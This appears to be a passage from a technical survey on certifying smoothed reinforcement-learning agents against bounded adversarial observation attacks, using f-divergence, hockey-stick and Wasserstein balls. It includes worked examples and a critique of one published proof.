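Under this assumption δ_2, …, δ_T are all zero, so the density ratio q/p depends on o_1 alone. When we average f of this ratio under p, everything that happens after o_1 integrates to 1, whatever the policy and the environment. What remains is the divergence between two Gaussians:

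D_f(q‖p) = ∫ f(N(o_1; s_1 + δ_1, σ²I) / N(o_1; s_1, σ²I)) N(o_1; s_1, σ²I) do_1.

Li and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a change to the first observation affects later observations and actions, but a later attack can still do more damage. In the running example, one policy won exactly when the noise in one coordinate of its first observation stayed below 1.28σ. If the policy uses its fiftieth observation instead, a first-step attack leaves its winning probability at 0.9, while an attack at step 50 lowers it to 0.783. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a first-step attacker is not the strongest against every policy.

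However, the assumption affects only the certificate's radius. The certificate remains valid if no attack within the budget causes a larger divergence than the worst first-step attack, even if another attack does more harm to a particular policy. For fixed attacks with an l₁ or l₂ budget, this condition holds because ‖δ‖₂ is at most ε.

The condition fails for norms above l₂. Li and colleagues define the budget for every finite norm but derive radii only for l₁ and l₂. Under an l₄ budget, an attacker in a 200-step game of CartPole can spread the changes over 800 coordinates instead of the four in the first observation. With ε = σ/2, the total l₂ length of the changes can then reach 2.66σ instead of 0.71σ. The total variation radius has to be 0.82, but calculating it from the first observation alone gives 0.28.

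### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Kumar and colleagues supply the missing proof for l₂ budgets and reactive attackers. They take any event A that has probability w without an attack, such as the agent scoring above some threshold, and find how far an attacker can lower that probability. Their argument has four steps.

1. **Remove the attacker's randomness.** For any given event, some deterministic attacker does at least as well as a randomised one, as an earlier section explained.
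2. **Find the worst event for a given attack.** The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, identifies the event of unattacked probability w that the attack makes least likely. It consists of the trajectories with the lowest density ratios q/p.
3. **Spend any unused budget.** Fix everything that happens before the last observation. The log of the ratio is linear in the last observation error, so the worst event is a half-space of possible last errors. Lengthening the last shift moves the Gaussian's centre further out of this half-space and makes the event less likely.
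4. **Merge the shifts, starting from the end.** The length of the last shift is now whatever budget remains, so only its direction can depend on the observation just before it. The direction makes no difference to the probabilities, because the noise has the same spread in every direction, and the attacker can put the last shift into the first coordinate. The last two shifts are then both settled before the second-to-last observation, and the probabilities depend only on their combined length. A single shift of that length at the earlier step gives the same probabilities, both with and without the attack.

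Repeating the merge moves the whole budget to the first coordinate of the first observation. The comparison then involves only one normal variable, which gives the bound from the running example:

q(A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) − ε/σ).

Applying this to the event that A does not happen gives an upper bound, q(A) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) + ε/σ).

The proof does not require the environment to be a Markov decision process. It also covers agents that see only part of the state or act on several recent frames, as long as each frame keeps the noise and the perturbation it received when it first appeared.

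### From events to divergences

A bound on the probability of every event also limits every hockey-stick divergence, which is the largest value of q(A) − θp(A) over all events A, less a constant. With w = p(A), the upper bound gives

q(A) − θp(A) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) + ε/σ) − θw.

A first-step attack of length ε attains equality for every w when A is the event that the first error in the direction of the shift exceeds some cut-off. So no attack within the budget has a larger hockey-stick divergence. Setting θ = 1 gives the same result for total variation.

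Other f-divergences are weighted sums of hockey-stick divergences. If f is twice differentiable, a formula in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) is equivalent to

D_f(q‖p) = ∫ f″(θ) H_θ(q‖p) dθ, over θ from 0 to infinity,

where H_θ is the hockey-stick divergence. The weight f″(θ) is 1/θ for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and 2 for the chi-squared divergence. It is never negative, because f is convex, so if a first-step attack maximises every H_θ, it also maximises the integral. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) extends the decomposition to general convex functions, including those with corners.

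This proves the first-step assumption for Gaussian noise and an l₂ budget. The radius from a single observation is valid for every f-divergence and every attacker within the budget, reactive or not. It is also valid for l₁ budgets.

### The same theorem in differential privacy

Smith and Thakurta (2022) proved an equivalent result for data privacy in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*. Their "attacker" is an analyst who asks a series of questions about private data, receives answers with added Gaussian noise, and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Changing one person's data shifts the answers, just as an attack shifts the observations. The paper shows that if the squares of the shifts always sum to at most μ², the whole series is no easier to tell apart from an unshifted one than a single answer shifted by μ is.

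Their proof generates the whole series from one random number. Measure shifts as fractions of the budget, and let W₀ be a normal variable with variance 1, whose mean is 1 under attack and 0 otherwise. If the first shift is 0.6, the first noisy value can be

W₁ = 0.6W₀ + U₁,

where U₁ is independent noise with variance 0.64. This W₁ has variance 1 and a mean of 0.6 or 0, as it should. Suppose the attacker sees W₁ and then chooses a second shift of 0.8. The next value can be

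W₂ = 0.8W₀ − 0.75U₁,

which has variance 1, a mean of 0.8 or 0, and noise independent of that in W₁. A smaller second shift would need a different formula for W₂ but would not change W₁, so the procedure never needs to know the attacker's next choice. It also works in the same way whether W₀ has mean 0 or 1. By the data-processing inequality, the f-divergence of the whole series is therefore at most that of W₀ alone.

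*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an independent proof based on a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the argument further. It proves that tracking the remaining budget is safe against reactive choices whenever the amount a step uses, combined with the budget left afterwards, never exceeds the budget before the step. Gaussian noise meets this condition because taking a shift of ν from a budget of μ leaves √(μ² − ν²), and the two parts combine to exactly μ.

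### A short proof for the KL divergence

For the KL divergence, a direct calculation is enough. The log of the density ratio is a sum over steps, so

KL(q‖p) = Σ E_q[log(N(o_t; s_t + δ_t, σ²I) / N(o_t; s_t, σ²I))].

Given the history up to s_t, a deterministic attacker's δ_t is a fixed vector. The expected value of the logarithm is then the KL divergence between two Gaussians, ‖δ_t‖₂²/(2σ²). Averaging over histories gives

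KL(q‖p) = E_q[Σ ‖δ_t‖₂²]/(2σ²) ≤ ε²/(2σ²).

A randomised attacker produces a mixture of such distributions, and the bound still holds because the divergence is convex. In the running example the radius is 0.125, so the KL certificate of 0.722 also holds against reactive attackers.

This proof limits only the average squared shift, so the KL ball also contains attacks that occasionally exceed the budget. For example, an attacker could leave the first observation unchanged and shift the second by 2ε only when the first error falls in the top quarter of its distribution. The average squared shift is still ε², and with ε = σ/2 the KL divergence is still 0.125. But the chi-squared divergence is 0.430, above the radius of 0.284 for attackers who always keep to the budget.

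### Other kinds of noise

With Gaussian noise, a larger shift is easier to detect than a smaller one, whatever the test. Without such a ranking, an adaptive attack can cause a larger divergence than any fixed attack.

Total variation measures how well an observer could guess whether an episode was under attack. If attacked and unattacked episodes are equally common, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. Suppose the first observation gives the observer a clue half the time, and the clue is right 75% of the time. At the second step the attacker has two options:

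- Option A reveals the truth 20% of the time and otherwise gives no information.
- Option B always gives a clue, which is right 65% of the time.

If the attacker commits to either option in advance, the best guess about whether an attack took place is right 70% of the time, so the total variation distance is 0.40. An attacker who picks A after a first-step clue and B otherwise raises these figures to 72.5% and 0.45. This attack lies outside a ball of radius 0.40, so the minimum over that ball would not be a certificate.

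Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, exact accounting is safe for every budget only if all combinations of steps can be ranked by how easy they are to detect. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that exact accounting can fail even for subsampled Gaussian noise, where each shift takes effect only some of the time. The same thing would happen here if an unreliable connection delivered only some of the attacker's changes.

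The first-step radius does extend to Laplace noise with an l₁ budget. As noted earlier, putting the whole budget into one coordinate then maximises every f-divergence, so two shifts of sizes a and b never produce a larger divergence than one shift of size a + b, as Regehr and colleagues require.

For Rényi divergences of a fixed order, the bounds for each step also sum to a valid bound on the whole episode when the attacker reacts to earlier steps. For the attacks on actions that Mu and colleagues consider, an attacker who may change k actions can therefore cause at most k times the divergence of one change, even if they choose which actions to change based on the game so far. The first-step radius remains unproved for combinations of noise and norm in which no single shift is worst for every divergence.

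### The effect of longer episodes

For a fixed total budget, the radius does not depend on the number of steps T. An attacker with ε = σ/2 can cause the same maximum divergence over 100 steps as over 10,000.

If the limit applies to each step separately, an attacker who can shift every observation by a length of c can reach a total length of c√T over T steps. The KL radius is therefore c²T/(2σ²), which grows in proportion to T. The table assumes c = 0.05σ and an agent that wins 90% of episodes without an attack, whatever their length. Its last column uses the bound of Kumar and colleagues.

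| Steps | Largest total shift | KL radius | Total variation radius | Guaranteed probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5σ | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.783 |
| 400 | σ | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.611 |
| 1,600 | 2σ | 2 | 0.683 | 0.236 |
| 10,000 | 5σ | 12.5 | 0.988 | 0.0001 |

To keep the radius constant, the defender would have to increase σ in proportion to √T, which gives the agent worse and worse observations.

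A larger radius weakens the guarantee less when the reward accumulates over many separate parts of an episode. Kumar and colleagues note that in a full game of Pong, the budget needed to attack the average reward grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Suppose an episode consists of 25 independent rounds of the running example, with an attack budget of σ/2 in each. The total budget is 2.5σ, and the KL radius is 3.125, or 25 times the radius for one round. The term log E_p[exp(−J/ν)] in the KL dual is also 25 times as large, so the certificate for the total number of wins is 25 × 0.722, which is still 0.722 wins per round. The total variation guarantee falls from 0.703 to 0.17 wins per round, because the ball contains distributions that replace 79% of episodes with ones in which the agent loses every round.

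### One ball for the episode or one for each transition

Robust Markov decision processes also use divergence balls, but they put a separate one around each transition distribution. In the version that Xu and colleagues study, the adversary may replace the distribution of the next state by any other within divergence ρ, independently for each step, state and action. For a deterministic policy that takes action a in state s at step t, the worst-case value satisfies

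V_t(s) = r_t(s, a) + min E_P[V_{t+1}(s′)],

where the minimum is over all distributions P in the ball for that step, state and action. One can solve this backwards from the last step.

The adversary here gets a new allowance at every step, whereas a ball over trajectories gives it one allowance for the whole episode. Suppose an agent has to survive ten steps and falls with probability 0.01 at each, so its survival probability is 0.904. With a total variation ball of radius 0.02 around each transition, the adversary can raise the chance of falling to 0.03 at every step, which lowers the survival probability to 0.737. With a single trajectory ball of radius 0.02, the survival probability is at least 0.884. A trajectory ball of radius 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.183, contains everything the separate balls allow, and with it the survival probability is at least 0.721.

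The two approaches also need different data. Xu and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a simulator that can start from any state and action. They draw the same number of samples for each combination of step, state and action. The trajectory-ball approach needs only complete episodes played from the start, so it also works for agents that see camera frames.

Separate balls suit an attacker with a limit at each step, but not one with a total budget of ε. The second attacker could use it all at any one step, so every ball would have to be large enough for a shift of ε. Over 100 steps, the certificate would then have to hold against an attacker who can shift every observation by ε, a total Euclidean length of 10ε.

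## How much the relaxation loses

A certificate from a divergence ball can be lower than the policy's true worst case for two reasons. First, the ball may contain reward distributions that no attack within the budget could cause in any game, and how many it contains depends on the divergence. Second, it contains distributions in which the environment's own randomness has changed, and no choice of divergence removes these.

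### Comparing the divergences

In the running example, the agent wins 90% of games without an attack. No attack with ε/σ = 0.5 can reduce its win rate below 78.3%, whatever the game. The table gives the certificate from each ball for this agent at four budgets.

| ε/σ | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared | Hockey-stick, best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
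| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.783 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.507 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.236 |

The last column equals Kumar and colleagues' bound at every budget. Among the other three divergences, chi-squared does best at small budgets and total variation at large ones. The chi-squared radius, exp(ε²/σ²) − 1, grows so fast that at ε/σ = 2 the ball contains a distribution under which the agent always loses.

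The Kullback–Leibler (KL) certificate is too low because the KL radius counts changes that don't affect the probability of winning. Even when a shift of σ/2 lowers that probability to 0.783, the divergence between the two win–loss distributions is only 0.059, less than half of the total of 0.125. The rest comes from changes in the relative likelihood of different winning episodes, and of different losing ones. The worst distribution in the ball makes no such changes, so its whole divergence of 0.125 comes from making losses more likely.

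The hockey-stick divergence avoids this waste if θ is right. Let K_θ be the largest value of q(A) − θp(A) that any attack within the budget can cause, over all events A. For θ of at least 1, this is simply the hockey-stick radius. If the agent loses with probability ℓ when nobody attacks, then every q in the ball satisfies

q(loss) ≤ θℓ + K_θ.

As a function of ℓ, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope θ. The exact limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(ℓ) + ε/σ), is a concave curve. Each line touches this curve at one point and lies above it everywhere else. The line that touches at ℓ = 0.1 has slope θ ≈ 1.675, which is the density ratio at the cut-off of 1.28σ, where the agent in the worst-case game switches from winning to losing.

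Small errors in θ have little effect on the certificate, which is 0.779 at θ = 1.5 and 0.774 at θ = 2. Larger errors matter more, and at θ = 3 the certificate is 0.696, which is worse than with total variation (θ = 1).

### All the hockey-stick constraints together

A game with more than two possible rewards has more than one event to bound. For rewards that are never negative, the expected reward is the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities,

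E[J] = ∫ P(J ≥ g) dg, over g from 0 to infinity.

Kumar and colleagues apply their event bound at every threshold g, which gives

E_q[J] ≥ ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(J ≥ g)) − ε/σ) dg.

This method adapts one from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which certifies a classifier's average confidence score. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution of the scores gave better guarantees than ignoring it.

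Imposing the hockey-stick constraints for all values of θ gives the same bound. For each threshold, one of the lines touches the curve at the corresponding point, so every q that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies the event bound at every threshold. Adding KL or chi-squared constraints would not tighten the bound, because those divergences are weighted sums of hockey-stick divergences.

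The threshold bound is the highest that any method can prove using only the reward distribution and ε/σ. Consider a one-step game in which the reward falls as the noise in one coordinate of the observation rises. We can give J any distribution by choosing how the reward depends on the noise. An attacker who raises that coordinate by ε then simultaneously lowers every exceedance probability to exactly the value in the integral. Any bound that uses only the reward distribution and ε/σ must hold for this game too.

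In practice, a few constraints are enough. A reward with k possible values has k − 1 thresholds that matter, and each needs one value of θ. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* proves a result of this kind for classifiers, which Rose and Oprea restate. Suppose the defender knows only that the correct label has probability at least P_a and that a rival has probability at most P_b. The theorem says that two hockey-stick constraints, with well-chosen values α and β of θ, certify the label whenever that information allows any certificate at all. They work by bounding the label's lead over the rival from below by

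1 − α(1 − P_a) − K_α − βP_b − K_β.

The terms with α bound the probability that the classifier does not choose the correct label, and those with β bound the probability that it chooses the rival label. With P_a = 0.7, P_b = 0.2 and ε/σ = 0.5, the best values are α ≈ 1.15 and β ≈ 1.34. The correct label then has a probability of at least 0.510 and the rival at most 0.366, so a perturbation of this size cannot change the predicted label.

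Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, accept that using the full set of hockey-stick constraints makes the relaxation exact, but call doing so infeasible. This is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise, because K_θ has a simple formula and few values of θ are needed. Hockey-stick divergences are generally harder to compute for other noise, and the framework's developers used them only for Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues obtained better certificates for Laplace noise by a different method, and they attribute the improvement to the framework's relaxation being loose.

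The best divergence also depends on the noise. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) works out the case of a single observation with uniform noise. It divides the possible observations into regions where the density ratio is constant. The worst classifier gives the correct label first in the regions that the attack makes least likely, and continues until it reaches the known probability. In the earlier example, with noise between −γ and γ and a shift of γ/2, the worst classifier gives the correct label throughout the quarter of the range that becomes unreachable, so a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.65. The total variation ball of radius 0.25 also gives 0.65, so it loses nothing here.

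### Can one constraint beat the threshold method?

With exact probabilities, the threshold method gives bounds at least as tight as those from Mu and colleagues' method, which uses a single hockey-stick constraint for l₂ attacks. A single constraint defines a larger set than all the hockey-stick constraints together, so the minimum over that set cannot be higher. Mu and colleagues argue the opposite, that their bounds are at least as tight as the threshold method's.

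Suppose a game has rewards 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 when nobody attacks, so the expected reward is 1.4. Under an attack with ε/σ = 0.5, the probability of earning at least 1 is no less than 0.783, down from 0.9, and the probability of earning 2 is no less than 0.309, down from 0.5. The threshold bound is the sum of these two lower limits, 1.091.

| Constraint | Certified expected reward |
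|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.005 |
| One hockey-stick, best θ (1.147) | 1.019 |
| Chi-squared | 1.046 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.054 |
| Two hockey-sticks (θ = 1.675 and 0.882) | 1.091 |

The worst distribution in the single hockey-stick ball gives the three rewards probabilities of 0.261, 0.459 and 0.280. This reduces the probability of earning at least 1 to 0.739, which is lower than any attack can make it. A single line has to be used for both thresholds, and the best compromise touches the curve at ℓ = 0.3, halfway between the two relevant probabilities, 0.1 and 0.5.

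A defender who knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 2 and average 1.4 could prove the same bound, 1.019. Halving the rewards puts them between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.7, and 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.7) − 0.5) = 1.019. So in this example, knowing the reward distribution does not improve the single-constraint bound. KL and chi-squared now give stronger bounds than the hockey-stick divergence, although they gave weaker ones when there were only two rewards.

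Mu and colleagues' published argument for the opposite conclusion starts from the dual objective with the rewards grouped by threshold. It then applies Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The inequality requires weights that sum to 1, but they use the exceedance probabilities, which in the example are 1, 0.9 and 0.5 and sum to 2.4.

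The proof still fails with corrected weights. If the weights are the probabilities of the individual rewards, Jensen's inequality replaces the average of f* over rewards with f* at the mean reward. The last line of the derivation then replaces the mean with the random reward J, as if the two expressions were equal. In general they are not, and the difference undoes the inequality obtained from Jensen. The starting expression also differs from the bound of Kumar and colleagues, which applies the event bound to the separate thresholds.

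Mu and colleagues report higher certificates in their experiments than the threshold method gives. The advantage grew with the attack budget, especially in the Atari game Freeway, and shrank as they increased σ. They suggest that more noise makes rewards more variable, which makes sample averages less accurate.

Sampling error alone cannot explain the advantage if both methods use their standard margins. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, the threshold method lowers every exceedance probability by 0.016. The single-constraint method averages a quantity computed from each episode's reward, with a margin of 0.016 times that quantity's range. Adding up the straight-line bounds over all thresholds gives the same margin, so the threshold bound is still at least as high as the single-constraint bound.

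Differences in implementation could explain it. For example, the comparison may have used too few thresholds. In the example with three rewards, a bound that uses only the threshold at 1 gives 0.783, well below 1.019.

Another possibility concerns J_min, the smallest possible reward, which appears in the constraint of the hockey-stick dual. A program that uses the lowest reward in the sample instead can never certify less than that reward, however large the budget. Suppose an agent scores 15 in half of 10,000 episodes and 20 in the other half, but a score of 0 is possible. At ε/σ = 2, the threshold method certifies 8.4, because the sample could have missed rare episodes with very low scores that an attack would make more common. The program using the sample minimum would certify at least 15. This gap would grow with the budget and, if the extra noise produces some low-scoring episodes, shrink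 as σ rises, as in the published results. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

### Games decided by luck

Suppose the running example is a raffle that the agent wins with probability 0.9 whatever it does. Attacks on its observations can't change that probability, so the true worst case is 0.9. The hockey-stick certificate is still 0.783, because it depends only on the winning probability and ε/σ.

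The distribution that attains 0.783 keeps the observations and the policy the same but changes the odds of the raffle from 90% to 78.3%. No attack on observations can change these odds, so the distribution lies outside D and the convex hull of D. But its hockey-stick divergence from the reference distribution is within the radius for every θ, so it lies in every f-divergence ball large enough to contain D.

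This is consistent with the proof by Kumar and colleagues that their bound is tight. In their worst-case game, an attack does lower the winning probability from 0.9 to 0.783. That game and the raffle can't be distinguished using only the rewards of unattacked episodes. A certificate based on those rewards has to be valid for both, so it guarantees only 0.783 for the raffle too.

Lee and colleagues define a certificate as the lowest probability of the correct label under attack among all classifiers that give that label the same probability without an attack as the one being certified. This bound is "tight" because some classifier attains it, but it is exact for a particular classifier only if that classifier is the worst one. Exact certificates for a given network exist, but computing them is NP-complete in general for networks built from piecewise linear functions.

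Most games lie between the two extremes. Suppose the agent loses 10% of its games, half through bad luck alone and half by misreading one observation when the noise exceeds a cut-off. The strongest attack then lowers the winning probability to 0.825, so the certificate of 0.783 is 0.042 too low.

It is hard to measure how far real agents are from the worst case. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents and found that the agents did much better than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

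### Certificates that use more information

Changing the smoothing noise doesn't remove the need for information beyond the probability of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues prove that, for binary classifiers, a certificate that uses only this probability is limited whatever the noise. If the attacker may change each of d pixels by up to some amount, the largest amount the certificate can usefully cover shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

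They suggest that one way round the limit is to collect more information about the classifier. The framework based on f-divergences has a "full-information" version that uses the whole distribution of the model's outputs, but Yang and colleagues describe it as 100 times slower than methods that use only the probability. For an agent, collecting the whole distribution of total reward takes no extra work, since every episode yields a reward. But as the raffle shows, we cannot tell from this distribution alone whether the observations matter.

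#### Separating luck from noise

With a simulator, the defender can separate the two by fixing the random seed that determines the environment's chance events and varying only the smoothing noise. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers any environment, so it applies to each seed separately. If w_u is the probability of winning with seed u, then under any attack

probability of winning ≥ average over u of Φ(Φ⁻¹(w_u) − ε/σ).

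The attacker normally does not know the seed, but the bound holds even if they do. In the raffle, w_u is 1 for 90% of seeds and 0 for the rest, so the bound is 0.9, with no loss. In the game with 5% bad luck, the bound equals the true worst case, 0.825. With exact probabilities, averaging over seeds never lowers the certificate, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) − ε/σ) is a convex function of w.

The method needs many runs for each seed. Even if the agent wins all of 100 runs with one seed, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that w_u is above 0.955, which guarantees a winning probability of at least 0.884 for that seed. The method also needs an environment that can replay the same random events, which is possible in a simulator but not in the real world.

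#### Gradients

Another approach is to measure how the expected reward responds to very small attacks. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the standard method finds nearly optimal radii but that the whole region it certifies can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible one. They enlarge the region without changing the noise by using the smoothed classifier's gradient as well as its output.

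The same unattacked episodes give the gradient for an agent. For a fixed attack δ, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to δ_t, at δ = 0, is

E_p[J · (o_t − s_t)]/σ².

If episodes with high readings tend to have lower rewards, raising the readings will lower the reward. In the raffle, the reward is independent of the noise, so the gradient is zero.

Knowing that the gradient is zero rules out the earlier worst-case game, in which the agent loses only when the noise is too high. In the worst remaining game, the agent loses when the noise is more than 1.645σ above or below zero. Each tail has probability 0.05, so small shifts in either direction have no first-order effect. A shift of σ/2 raises the losing probability from 0.1 to only 0.142, so with the gradient known, the certificate rises from 0.783 to 0.858. Knowing higher derivatives would narrow the gap further. Averaging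 over Gaussian noise makes the function so smooth that, in principle, all its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere.

For an agent, however, the certificate of 0.858 covers only attacks fixed in advance. Suppose an agent makes two noisy observations and loses if the second error is above 1.28σ after a positive first error, or below −1.28σ after a negative one. Without an attack, it wins 90% of the time. The gradient for fixed attacks is zero, because pushing the second reading up helps as often as it hurts. But an attacker who learns the sign of the first error from the agent's action can always push the second reading in the harmful direction, which lowers the winning probability to 0.783, below the certificate. A gradient method for reactive attackers would have to measure the effect of each change given the history, not just on average.

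Estimating the gradient is also difficult, and Mohapatra and colleagues note that the naive approach needs too many samples. In the running example, the gradient's length is at most 0.18/σ. For CartPole with 200 steps, the gradient has 800 coordinates, and estimating it from 10,000 episodes gives a typical error of about 0.09/σ. For 100 frames of 84 × 84 pixels, it has about 700,000 coordinates, and the same number of episodes gives a typical error of about 2.7/σ, 15 times the largest possible gradient.

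#### Knowledge of the model's structure

If the defender can inspect the model, the search for the worst case can exclude functions that the model could not compute. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, and obtain stronger guarantees than those that must hold for every classifier. However, their method does not work for an arbitrary policy, and the ability to handle any policy is a main attraction of smoothing.

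## Wasserstein balls and moment sets as alternatives

An f-divergence depends only on how probable each outcome is under the two distributions, not on how far apart the outcomes are, so divergence balls need smoothing noise. Wasserstein balls and moment sets are also convex but do not need this noise. A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves, and a moment set fixes averages such as the mean and variance.

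### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of turning p into q by moving probability, is

W_c(q, p) = min E[c(x′, x)],

where x has distribution p, x′ has distribution q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them, called transport plans. The cost c(x′, x) of moving a unit of probability from x to x′ is usually the distance between them or its square.

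Suppose p puts all its probability on 0 and q puts all of it on 0.01. With distance as the transport cost, W_c is 0.01. The total variation distance is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, and both would be the same if q put all its probability on 1,000. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, describe divergences as a way to model errors in likelihoods and transport distances as a way to model errors in outcomes. They also construct sets that allow both kinds of error, so an adversary can move each outcome and change its probability.

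If an attacker shifts each sensor reading by at most ε, the distribution of attacked readings lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the distribution of unattacked readings, with or without noise. The ball limits only the average shift, so it also contains distributions produced by attacks that leave most readings unchanged and shift a few by much more than ε.

If a loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expectation changes by at most Lρ over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, as Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A policy that steers right whenever a reading exceeds 0.5 has no such L, because its action jumps at the threshold. But if the agent makes one observation with Gaussian noise, its probability of winning changes by at most 0.399/σ per unit of shift, whatever the policy. In the running example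 this gives a certificate of 0.9 − 0.399 × 0.5 = 0.7005, almost the same as the 0.703 from total variation.

A Wasserstein radius is harder to choose for whole episodes, because a shift of 0.02 that makes a car turn right instead of left soon sends it along a very different trajectory. To find a radius at which the ball contains all of D, the defender would have to bound how fast such differences grow through the policy and the environment. A divergence ball needs no such bound, because the policy and transition terms cancel in the density ratio.

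### A dual with a search inside it

The worst expected loss over the ball has a dual with a single multiplier λ:

max E_q[ℓ] over the ball = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λρ + E_p[sup over x′ of (ℓ(x′) − λc(x′, x))]}.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves this for continuous losses and costs. The upper-bound direction has a short proof. If φ_λ(x) denotes the inner supremum, then ℓ(x′) ≤ φ_λ(x) + λc(x′, x) for every x and x′. Averaging over a transport plan with cost at most ρ gives E_q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + E_p[φ_λ] for every λ ≥ 0.

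The Wasserstein dual requires a separate search for the most damaging x′ for each sample x, which means evaluating the loss at unsampled points, whereas the divergence dual needs only the rewards of the sampled episodes.

The search is easy in the setting of Chen and colleagues, where the loss is the maximum of K concave functions and the cost is convex. Each of these functions minus the cost is concave, so any local maximum of the difference is global. One can solve the problem for each function separately and keep the largest result. A newsvendor's loss has this form because it is the larger of two straight lines, one for unsold papers and one for missed sales.

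The search is generally hard for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard when the network uses ReLUs, which output the larger of their input and zero. For an agent, x′ could be the full list of changes to an episode's observations. The inner search would then be the attacker's original problem, with a penalty instead of a budget.

### Fixing the penalty

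Sinha and colleagues avoid the hard cases by fixing a large λ in advance. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the cost has curvature of at least 1 in every direction. Then ℓ(x′) − λc(x′, x) is strongly concave in x′ whenever λ > L, and gradient ascent finds the maximum quickly. Squared distance has curvature 2, so λ > L/2 is enough.

Training alternates between moving a training example uphill to an approximate maximiser x′ and adjusting the network to reduce its loss at x′. This took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Since ReLUs are not smooth, the method needs networks built from smoother units.

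Fixing λ means that the user no longer chooses the radius. The worst-case distribution moves each example x to its maximiser, and the bound is exact when the radius equals the average transport cost of these moves, ρ̂. At any other radius, λρ + E_p[φ_λ] is still a valid bound but may be too high. The bound needs no further correction for a fixed sample of test images, but a guarantee for the whole population needs an extra error term, which Sinha and colleagues say may be too large for security-critical uses.

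The bound also depends on the inner search finding the worst x′. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent could miss the worst x′ and so understate the loss. Their method matched or beat other training methods against small perturbations but did worse against large ones.

### A one-dimensional example

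Let the loss be x², with an average of 4 under p, and let the cost be the squared distance. For λ > 1 the inner search has the solution x′ = λx/(λ − 1), where the penalised loss is λx²/(λ − 1). For λ below 1 the supremum is infinite. The dual is therefore

minimise λρ + 4λ/(λ − 1) over λ > 1,

which has the solution λ = 1 + 2/√ρ and the value (2 + √ρ)². With ρ = 0.25, the best λ is 5 and the worst expected loss is 6.25. The worst-case distribution stretches every x by a quarter.

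If we fix λ = 5 in advance, the bound is 5ρ + 5. It equals the true worst case at ρ = 0.25 and exceeds it elsewhere:

| Radius ρ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound with λ = 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 10 | 25 |
| True worst case | 4 | 6.25 | 9 | 16 |

In this example the best λ is above 1 for every positive radius, so the search is always concave. With a loss of sin x, it may not be. Suppose p puts all its probability on 0. The search is then certain to be concave only if λ ≥ ½, and such values are optimal only for shifts of up to 0.74. At λ = 0.05, which is optimal for a shift of about 1.43, there is a second local maximum near −4.3, and a search that starts close to it can end there.

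The quadratic example also shows the effect of limiting only the average movement. Suppose x is 0 half the time and √8, or about 2.83, the other half. An attacker who can shift each reading by at most 0.5 can raise the expected loss to 5.66. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is 6.25, because the worst distribution puts all the allowed movement into the large readings and shifts them by 0.71.

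*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) addresses this by dividing the outcomes into regions and giving each its own transport budget. The dual then has one multiplier for each region. If the two values of x lie in separate regions and each region gets half the budget, the worst case falls to 5.66, exactly what the attacker can achieve. The ambiguity sets are convex because all the constraints are linear in the transport plan.

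### Noise, smoothness and a mistaken claim

Smoothing noise can supply the smoothness that ReLU networks lack. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* shows that if a loss lies between 0 and M, the gradient of its average over Gaussian noise changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of distance, whatever the network. A penalty above 2M/σ² therefore makes the search concave. With the paper's default of σ = 0.1, this threshold is 200M, but the experiments used penalties between 0.25 and 5. They also used the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper bound. The theorem therefore does not cover these experiments, though their searches may still have worked, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

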